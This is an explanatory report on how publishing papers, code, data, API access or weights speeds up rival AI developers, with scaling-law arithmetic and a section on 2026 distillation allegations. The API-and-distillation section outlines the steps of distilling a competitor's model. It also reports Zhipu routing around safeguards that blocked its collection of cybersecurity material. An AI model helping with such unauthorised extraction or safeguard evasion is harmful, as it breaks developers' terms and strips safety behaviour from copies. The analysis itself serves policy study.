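# Does releasing an AI model speed up other developers? Model size, training data and the decision to publish or withhold

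## What does it mean for a release to speed up other developers?

Some companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish only a description of what a new model can do, while others sell access to the model or put it online for anyone to download. Any of these may let another developer reach the same capability earlier than it otherwise would. The choice between publishing and withholding drew wide attention in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2.

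A release speeds up another developer if that developer reaches a result sooner than it would have without the release. This is hard to measure because nobody observes when the developer would have succeeded otherwise, so that date has to be estimated. For example, if a rival matches a published result two years after it came out, the publication may have saved the rival five years of work or made no difference, and we can't tell which from the two-year gap alone.

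### What a model consists of

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model's size (N) is its number of parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. It uses only 104 billion of them to process any one piece of text, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that routes each piece through a small part of the network. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every piece.

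The pieces of text are called tokens, and the amount of training data (D) is the number of tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into "un", "believe" and "able". Developers split text differently, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, as counted by its developers' own method. The same text comes to more than 15 trillion tokens by any of the other methods they tried.

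Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a dense model, it is roughly 6 × N × D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to compute how the parameters should change. For example, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a "32B" model trained on 22 trillion tokens. It has 32.2 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, so the main stage of training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For a mixture of experts, the number of active parameters replaces N.

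Weights are the trained parameter values, stored as a file. The file for the same 32B model takes up 70 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its 34.8 billion parameters, including the tables. A rival who can download the file doesn't have to perform roughly those 10²⁴ operations to get an equivalent model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) places weights at the center of debates on openness because they hold what the model has learned, and whoever has them can run the model, change it or adapt it to a new purpose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code.

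### What developers can disclose, and whom it helps

A developer can disclose any of the following, separately or together:

- the fact of a result, which gives others knowledge of feasibility: they learn that something can be done, though not how;
- the method, including hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers;
- the code that runs the training;
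- the training data, or the procedure for assembling it;
- use of the model through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests and returns the model's answers while the weights stay with the developer;
- the weights.

The K2 Team notes in *K2-Horizon* that developers of open-weight models rarely publish the data, intermediate states or decisions behind them. The team itself published nearly everything: final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

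Three groups may gain from a release. The first is frontier developers, whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. They already have the chips and the staff, so a rival's disclosure can give them an idea, or the confidence to spend heavily on one.

Followers, who build their own models from behind the leaders, can avoid a good deal of searching by copying settings that others have found to work. For three of its dense models, the K2 Team adopted the depth, width and attention settings of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is clear evidence that the release was useful to a follower, but it is unclear how many weeks or months it saved, since the team might have found workable values quickly without it.

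The remaining group adapts existing models, often by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on specialized data. By the end of 2025, Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to USCC. The most downloaded model on the site late that year was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had fine-tuned from a Qwen model.

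A release can affect one of these groups without affecting another. The weights of a middling model may be exactly what a hospital or start-up needs but be of no use to a frontier developer that passed that level a year ago. News that a very expensive training run has paid off may change a frontier developer's budget but have no effect on a university laboratory that could never afford the run. Free weights also help only those who can run them. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips) for running Kimi K3, so many would-be users can download the model but can't run it.

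*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses publication records and data from the code-sharing site GitHub to document a significant rise in research activity among language-model researchers after Meta released its model LLaMA. This is good evidence that the release helped people who study models and build on them, but much weaker evidence that any frontier developer reached its next model sooner. The release could still have helped frontier developers indirectly, because they can read and use what those researchers publish.

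### Counterfactual speed-up

The counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner a rival reaches a capability because of a release than it would have without it. The simplest version needs three quantities. Let T be the time at which the rival would succeed alone, P the time of publication, and r the time the rival needs to copy the result once it is public. With publication, the rival arrives at P + r or at T, whichever is earlier. The difference from T is

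speed-up = max(0, T − P − r).

The zero covers a rival who would have finished before copying could help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes now (P = 0), copying takes 9 months, and the rival's own project is equally likely to succeed in 6 months or in 18. If the project would take 6 months, the rival finishes before a copy would have been ready, so the speed-up is zero. If it would take 18, the rival copies instead and finishes at month 9, which is 9 months sooner. The expected speed-up is the average of zero and 9, or 4.5 months.

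Putting the average value of T, 12 months, into the formula gives 12 − 0 − 9 = 3 months, which is too low. Publication can save a lot of time for a rival who was far from finishing, but it doesn't delay one who was nearly done, so uncertainty about T raises the expected speed-up. Anyone estimating the effect of a real release therefore needs to consider the range of possible dates as well as the most likely one.

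Outsiders see the lag, which is the time between one developer's result and another developer matching it. In the invented example, the lag is six months when the release made no difference and nine months when the release saved the rival nine months. The table adds a harder case, also invented, in which copying takes two years and the rival would have needed five years alone.

| Invented case (P = 0) | T, months | r, months | Lag, months | Speed-up, months |
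|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival almost finished | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Rival far off, result fairly easy to copy | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rival far off, result hard to copy | 60 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

The longest lag here goes with the largest speed-up. A long lag shows that the result was hard to reach even with help, but the speed-up could still be large, because the result might have taken much longer without help. The speed-up could also be small when a rival matches the result quickly, since the rival may have been about to finish anyway.

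People who study the spread of AI models have run into this difficulty. A survey of the models that followed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reported how long other groups had taken to build comparable ones. A reader replied that the most interesting number was instead how much earlier those projects happened because of GPT-3's release. The survey's author answered that this was much harder to estimate, and gave a best guess of six months for Google and DeepMind, with a 90 percent confidence interval of one to eighteen months.

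### Multiple discovery and other routes

The main reason to expect a small T is multiple discovery, in which two or more groups reach the same result independently. The sociologist Robert K. Merton believed that this was the usual pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus. Charles Darwin had written over two-thirds of *On the Origin of Species* when he received a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace in June 1858 describing the same theory. If Wallace had sent his paper straight to a journal, someone could later have counted the months between the paper and Darwin's book and attributed that gap to Wallace's influence, although Darwin had reached the theory without him.

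AI developers read the same earlier papers and buy much the same chips, so near-simultaneous results should be common among them too. This is a reason to suspect that releases generally speed up other developers only a little, but it doesn't settle any particular case. To judge a particular case, one would want evidence of whether the rival's project was under way before the publication and was large enough that it could have succeeded.

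T also depends on routes other than the rival's own research. Commey treats the time an actor needs to obtain an adequate substitute as the shortest of the times along several routes: independent development, theft, leaks, access through intermediaries, a competitor's release, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding each month and the routes are independent, the chances add up. For example, if two routes would each take two years on average, the average wait with both available is one year. Commey applies this to attackers and defenders rather than to rival developers, but the reasoning carries over, and the other routes can make a speed-up considerably smaller.

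If we add to the first invented example a third developer who is certain to publish an equivalent result at month 4, the rival could copy that result by month 13. The unlucky value of T then falls from 18 months to 13. The original release can now save the rival at most four months, and the expected speed-up drops from 4.5 months to 2.

### Effects on investment

The formula treats T and r as fixed, but publication may change how much money, compute and staff a rival puts into the work. A striking result can persuade a company to fund a line of research it had neglected. The company then copies the result faster and also produces its later models sooner. The formula doesn't include this second gain because it covers only one capability.

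A release can also reduce investment. In the economic model of *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a firm considers the quality of the existing open model before deciding whether to develop a new one, and it may decide not to if the free model is good enough. A rival that makes this choice has a model to use, but it becomes able to build its own later than T, or never. The speed-up in its ability to build a model is then negative, which a formula with a floor of zero cannot represent.

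*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models an extreme case. Laboratories compete for a prize, and each normally keeps its findings to itself. If they all publish every capability finding immediately, they work from a single shared frontier, and each of three laboratories has a one-in-three chance of winning, regardless of how much it contributes. Extra research no longer gives a laboratory an advantage, so they all do less. In the paper's three-laboratory calibration, research can fall to less than a fifth of the level that would remain if the contest alone were removed.

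The paper's result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone publishes everything immediately. If laboratories delay publication, they get a head start, which restores some of the incentive to race. They also have a reason to hurry if they can keep some research private. The assumption is far from true when a single developer releases one model while its competitors publish nothing. The paper therefore gives reason to doubt that publication always raises investment, but little reason to expect an ordinary release to lower it.

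### Acceleration and misuse

Speeding up other developers is a separate concern from misuse, meaning harm that people do with the released model itself, such as running a fraud or breaking into a computer network. A release can raise one concern without the other. For example, a paper published without a model may help a rival laboratory and give a fraudster nothing to run. The weights of a model well behind the frontier may be useful to a fraudster without helping a rival laboratory.

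The risk of misuse also depends on attackers rather than rival laboratories. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who have the means to steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get it or a substitute. In Commey's model, a group that would wait a year on average for a substitute has about a 63 percent chance of having one by the end of the first year, so a release adds only the remaining 37 percent to its expected capability at that date. For opportunistic attackers who are unlikely to find a substitute, the release adds nearly all of the expected capability. A developer could therefore conclude that its model would teach rival laboratories almost nothing and still have a reason to withhold the weights.

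## What do a paper, code, data, API access and weights each give a rival?

To match an existing model, a rival mainly has to find a design and settings that work, write software that can run the training on many chips at once, prepare the training data, and pay for the compute. Each kind of disclosure reduces only some of these burdens.

The 2022 survey of GPT-3's successors examined nine models in depth. Unusually, it gives numerical estimates of what each disclosure saved other groups, or would have saved them if OpenAI had made it. The two groups that matter most for these estimates are EleutherAI and Meta. EleutherAI, a collective whose members mostly worked part-time, set out to replicate GPT-3 and released a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. That May, Meta released OPT-175B, which was as large as GPT-3.

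| Disclosure | Who gains | Best guess of the saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters (published) | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of the compute cost | 1–20% |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters (published) | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
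| A large dataset and the code to process it (unavailable) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Weights of OPT-175B and the similar model BLOOM | People applying models to specific tasks | half a month | 0–2 months |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the compute figure is based partly on a single expert's remark. Adding up the time savings would overstate the total, since a team can write code while it prepares data.

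### Papers

A paper mainly reduces how much a rival has to experiment. It shows that the approach works, which may have been the most valuable thing in the GPT-3 paper, and it can also give the rival the hyperparameters. Developers usually find these by training many small models with different settings, looking for a pattern, and extrapolating to the large model. They may also need to test a few learning rates over a large part of a full-sized run, because a rate that is too high can make training unstable.

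The survey's author reached the 8 percent figure by starting with his own guess that this search takes 35 percent of a project's compute. A researcher who had trained large models in industry told him it was "maybe 10%". He gave the researcher's estimate three times the weight of his own and got 16 percent. He then halved that, because a rival without GPT-3's settings could have borrowed slightly worse ones from other published models. He put the saving at about $440,000, on a compute bill of roughly $6 million.

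The halving, which is the counterfactual part of the estimate, is little more than a guess. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's values when it lacked the resources for its own search at 20 billion parameters, which supports the claim that the settings were useful. But if nobody publishes good settings, a team without those resources may just train a somewhat worse model on the same schedule, and an estimate in weeks doesn't capture that loss.

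### Code and shared training software

Training code saves engineering time. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the software has to split it across many chips and coordinate them. OpenAI didn't publish the software it used for GPT-3. EleutherAI worked on its own for more than a year before releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, and the survey's author thought that OpenAI's code would have saved it two months. Meta had more engineers with more experience, and its project log covers only about 11 weeks, so he estimated that the code would have saved Meta two weeks. Either team would still have had to adapt the code to its own hardware.

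Other companies had already given away much of what OpenAI withheld. In 2019 the chip company Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models, and later extended it to much larger models. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the BigScience research project, which built BLOOM, all used parts of it, and most combined it with DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 said that a high school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. One of EleutherAI's main developers found the two tools frustrating to extend but was glad to have them.

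Nvidia has a commercial reason to share code, since people who train models buy chips. An AI developer therefore gains less by keeping its own code private, because rivals can often get comparable code from a supplier. Late releases of code help leading developers little, because they already have private software that does the same job. The survey's author was 90 percent confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leaders' next models by no more than a month. He made an exception for code containing efficiency improvements that were new even to them.

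### Data

Publishing a dataset spares a rival the work of collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out what is unusable. EleutherAI did this work itself and published the result as the Pile. Removing duplicates alone took several days, so the survey's author inferred that the whole process took at least ten times as long. His estimate of a four-week delay is lower than his estimate for code because he thought preparing data was easier than writing efficient, bug-free training software.

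Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. The survey's author thought this might have saved Meta more than a week, though outside data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves. A volunteer project helped one of the largest technology companies, so disclosures can also help developers with more resources than the publisher.

Rivals still needed compute. EleutherAI had GPT-3's settings, its own dataset and Nvidia's software, but it trained a model only about one-ninth the size of GPT-3 and relied on the cloud company CoreWeave for free use of chips. BigScience needed €3 million worth of computing from French research agencies. The survey ranks compute as the largest obstacle to replicating GPT-3 and scarce expertise as the next largest.

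### API access and distillation

A rival with API access gets none of the developer's code, data or parameters. It can, however, distill the model, using as many answers as it can pay for. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. The developer of the original, or "teacher", loses none of its own capability, but the rival's "student" may improve much sooner than it otherwise would. It works in four steps, the last of them optional:

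1. The rival collects tasks, such as programming problems or requests from its own customers, and records the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
2. It filters the answers. It can run code to see if it works, check mathematical results, or ask a model to grade the rest.
3. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, just as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text.
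4. It may then let the student attempt new tasks, have the teacher grade the attempts, and adjust the student toward those that score well.

Filtering can also select solutions that suit the student. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) used the student to select whichever of several teacher solutions was most predictable to it. When the teachers were available only through an API, this raised the student's scores by an average of four points over plain distillation.

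The rival still has to train or obtain a base model good enough to learn from the answers, and pay for the chips that run the finished student. The student also doesn't automatically learn the teacher's safeguards. For example, a student trained only on answers to coding questions gets no examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon.

Academic experiments show that a student model can learn far more from reasoning than from final answers, but the benefit depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta on solutions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student got 3 percent right after training on questions and final answers, but 52 to 55 percent after training on solutions with reasoning. On the harder MATH benchmark, it got 11 percent with final answers alone and 12 to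 16 percent with reasoning. The untuned model had scored about 1 percent on both, perhaps because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form, so part of the improvement may have been in format rather than mathematical skill.

Developers can try to protect their models by hiding the reasoning or showing only a summary, which makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. In the same experiments, summaries still helped the student, though less than full reasoning did. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that students can learn multi-step tasks, such as planning a trip, from frontier models whose reasoning stays hidden. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the method beat a standard approach that uses the teacher's reasoning. These experiments all used small students and don't show how many months a large laboratory would save.

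### The 2026 allegations

The most detailed public claims about distillation by rival laboratories come from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer, in violation of Anthropic's terms. In September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added other companies and much larger numbers.

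| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
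| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected, rather than as training examples. Even the largest count, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, is small next to the data for a whole model. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, an assumption made here for scale, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the 22 trillion used to train the K2 Team's 32B model. Distilled text could still matter far more than its volume suggests, because it consists of worked examples of what the rival wants its model to do. The campaigns mostly concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

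Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in these areas with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it published no figures for this. It also says that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind these statements, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and argues for restricting their access to chips.

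US agencies have gone further than Anthropic. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. MeriTalk reports that the agencies also listed OpenAI, Google and xAI models among the targets and put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The science adviser Michael Kratsios was more cautious in an earlier White House memorandum, writing that the distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

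Newswav's *Chinese AI firms accused of illicitly copying Claude model* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on an earlier accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, quotes the ministry as saying that the accusations lack evidence and apply a double standard, since many US companies distill Chinese models. The ministry also points to the very short interval between US and Chinese releases. A short interval would leave little time to distill the newest US model,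 but a laboratory could have been learning from earlier ones for months.

The evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs is mixed. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This is some evidence of such training, but people post Claude's answers online, so a model could also pick up the name from ordinary web data. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers said the public evidence for distillation was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

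If Anthropic's account is broadly right, rivals value API outputs and can start using a new release almost at once. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. How much this access sped up the laboratories' work is still unknown, because they could also use other models. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model hindered Zhipu's collection of cybersecurity material, Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model, according to Anthropic. A developer that restricts its own API may therefore delay rivals very little if comparable models remain easy to query. US export controls don't prevent such queries, since they cover transfers of a model. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune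 (2026).

### Weights

Released weights remove the whole cost of training the model, including the compute. Yet the 2022 survey put the speedup from them at half a month, and only for "downstream" tasks, which are particular uses such as summarizing documents. The survey predicted that open weights would at least double the amount of relevant research, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. The estimated speedup was still small because researchers could already study similar models through APIs, and other groups were about to grant access to comparable weights.

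He thought the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM did little to help frontier developers. The two models came out about two years after GPT-3, and Google and DeepMind had built better models by then. A company that wanted to train something more advanced needed chips, data and engineers, which it couldn't get from an older model's weights.

Later practice supports part of this argument. Developers now routinely build on released weights, as the many derivatives of Qwen show, and sometimes several developers train the same model in turn. One student model in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* began as a Llama model from Meta, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its own model R1 before the researchers trained it further. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 US start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry is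 a party to the dispute, but the start-ups' request suggests that losing these models would slow them down. Half a month now looks much too low for companies like these.

Weights also make distillation easier. A rival can run the teacher model on its own chips, so the original developer can't see what the rival is doing or cut off its access later. The rival can also read the teacher's full reasoning and the probability it gave every possible token at each step, which gives the student model more information than the written answer alone.

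The argument that open weights arrive too late to help frontier developers has weakened. According to The Insider, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks at its launch and trailed only the two leading US models. Even a leading developer could use an open-weight model this close to the frontier as a teacher model or a source of design ideas. But a laboratory that wants to surpass every existing model still has to pay for a new training run, so weights probably save followers far more time than they save leaders.

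### What technical reports leave out

The GPT-3 paper gave the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each version of the model, along with the mixture of training data. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The survey's author had estimated a 70 percent chance that the top developers would become more closed each year. Since the GPT-4 report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not given parameter or token counts for their flagship models. The documents they publish with new models mostly cover test results and safety.

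Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see the number of layers and the width of the network, even if the accompanying report doesn't mention them. The weights don't show the learning rate, the mixture of training data or the experiments that failed.

These omissions add to the searching a rival must do, but probably by less than they would have in 2020, because rivals can now copy settings from open-weight models, as the K2 Team did. But if only the leaders have found a method, a rival can't copy it from an open model, and searching for it could take much more than 8 percent of a project's compute.

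### Staff moves, rumors and leaks

Whatever a developer decides to publish, it also loses information when employees join a rival. An engineer who takes no files to a new job may still remember which approaches failed, and that can save the new employer months of experiments. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He later recalled that colleagues at DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, before GPT-3 came out. Moves like his make it hard to attribute a rival's project to a publication, though the timing doesn't prove that he brought the idea with him.

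Rumors can reveal that a project exists. A journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it.

Leaks of weights are rarer but give away much more. In 2022, a security specialist told an interviewer she couldn't think of a case of a stolen model, though she added that victims would probably have kept it quiet. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

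## How do model size and the amount of training data change what others can copy and use?

People who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights could run the 13-billion-parameter version on a single chip. GPT-3's weights would have been far less useful to most of these people because the file is about 13 times as large, although the two models scored about equally well on many tests. A developer's choice of model size therefore affects who gains from a release. The amount of training data matters mostly to rivals who want to build a copy, because more data makes training more expensive but doesn't make the finished model harder to run.

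### Training, running and storing a model

For a dense model, anyone can estimate the main costs from N and D, using the operation counts that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

- training: about 6 × N × D operations, once;
- running: about 2 × N operations for every token the model reads or writes;
- storing: about 2 × N bytes, if each parameter takes up 16 bits.

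The first two estimates leave out "attention", the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, attention typically used less than 10 percent of the compute for models of that time. It takes a larger share when the model processes very long texts.

If a developer trains the same model on twice as much data, it costs twice as much to replicate, but people who download the weights get a better model that costs no more to run. If the developer instead doubles the number of parameters, the costs of replicating and running the model both double.

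A chip has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs, so a model too large for one chip needs several, with fast connections between them. Users can shrink the model by rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality.

### How size and data affect quality

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is lower for better models. A loss of 2 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 percent, on a geometric average. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

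L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training data, D. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

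The published values were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper by reading each dot's position and color, then refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

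The last column gives the ratio of training tokens to parameters that each fit recommends at roughly the scale of Chinchilla, the large model that Hoffmann's team built to test its conclusions. The team later confirmed that its original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The correction matters less than it might appear from the table, because the team had also estimated the best ratio in two ways that didn't rely on the formula. Both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

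Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. The difference grows with compute. With 100 times the compute, the earlier advice gives a model 29 times as large, and the later advice gives one 10 times as large.

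Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers normally lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took some of their measurements partway through, before the learning rate had reached its lowest values. This made the loss look worse than it would have if they had planned to stop there. They also used mostly smaller models.

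Developers followed the earlier advice for a while. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, used about as much training data as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues then used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The comparison rests on only two large training runs, but the difference is big, and Chinchilla also needs only a quarter of the compute to run. If developers had kept to the earlier advice, their models would have been much harder for outsiders to use.

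### The same loss at different sizes

With the corrected values, GPT-3's size and data give a loss of about 2.01. The penalty for limited data (0.13) is more than twice the penalty for limited size (0.06), so OpenAI could have reached the same loss with fewer parameters and more tokens. The table shows two such combinations, calculated from the formula.

| Way to reach a loss of 2.01 | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Operations per token when running | File at 16 bits |
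|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's actual choice | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 350 billion | 350 GB |
| Cheapest to train | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 82 billion | 82 GB |
| Smaller, with longer training | 13 billion | 5.7 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ | 26 billion | 26 GB |

The 13-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much compute to train as the 41-billion one, but saves about 56 billion operations on every token it processes. It uses less compute overall once people have run more than about 4.5 trillion tokens through it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget, and that developers exceed it to get small models that take little compute to run.

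Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to do this, because they pay for the training but the people who download the weights pay to run the model. A developer that wants many people to adopt its model can use extra compute in training to lower what those people pay.

More training data can only partly make up for a smaller model. According to the formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 360 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and a model with fewer than about 6 billion parameters could never reach it, because the size penalty alone would be too large. The exact numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 500 billion tokens. A better design or cleaner data can also lower the loss at any size.

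### GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B

Meta followed this approach with LLaMA. It wanted the best possible performance at a given running cost, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023).

| | GPT-3 (2020) | LLaMA-13B (2023) | GPT-3 relative to LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 13 billion | 13 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 0.3 times |
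| Training operations | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.8 × 10²² | 4 times |
| Operations per token when running | 350 billion | 26 billion | 13 times |
| File at 16 bits | 350 GB | 26 GB | 13 times |

LLaMA-13B fits on a single V100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. GPT-3 would need at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights.

Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. It won five of the seven common-sense tests for which they had scores from both models, though often narrowly. It scored 79.2 percent against GPT-3's 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible way to continue a description, but lost by 80.1 to 81.0 on PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks. On MMLU, it scored 46.9 percent against 43.9. The researchers took GPT-3's common-sense scores from OpenAI's paper instead of testing the model themselves,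 so small differences could come from how each team ran the tests, and it is safer to treat the two models as roughly equal.

LLaMA-13B did better than the scaling formula predicts. The formula gives it a loss of 2.05, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, since the models learned from different text, but the extra data alone probably doesn't explain why LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. Meta's team had also filtered its web pages carefully and improved the design of the network. The team took one design change from Google's paper on PaLM and another from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, and credited GPT-3 for a third. LLaMA needed less compute partly because other developers had published what worked for them.

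The final training run of LLaMA-13B used about 135,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Meta's earlier OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, used about 809,000 on the same type of chip. With the 2,048 chips Meta used for its largest LLaMA model, LLaMA-13B would take less than three days to train.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the LLaMA models took about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs of all four sizes used about 777. If the estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the electricity went to other things, presumably including experiments and failed runs. A rival that copies published settings can avoid part of this cost.

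### What frontier rivals learn from large and small models

A very large model is difficult for outsiders to replicate or run, but frontier developers may take it as evidence that a bigger training run is worth the money. GPT-3 is an example. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and showed in its paper that the larger ones were generally better.

A small model trained on a great deal of data tends to spread quickly because many people can run it, but the leading developers often already have its capabilities. Touvron and colleagues hoped that releasing LLaMA would "accelerate the development of large language models". By then, DeepMind already had Chinchilla, which was about 20 points ahead of LLaMA-13B on MMLU. The larger LLaMA-65B was competitive with Chinchilla, so even that version added little to what the leaders could already do.

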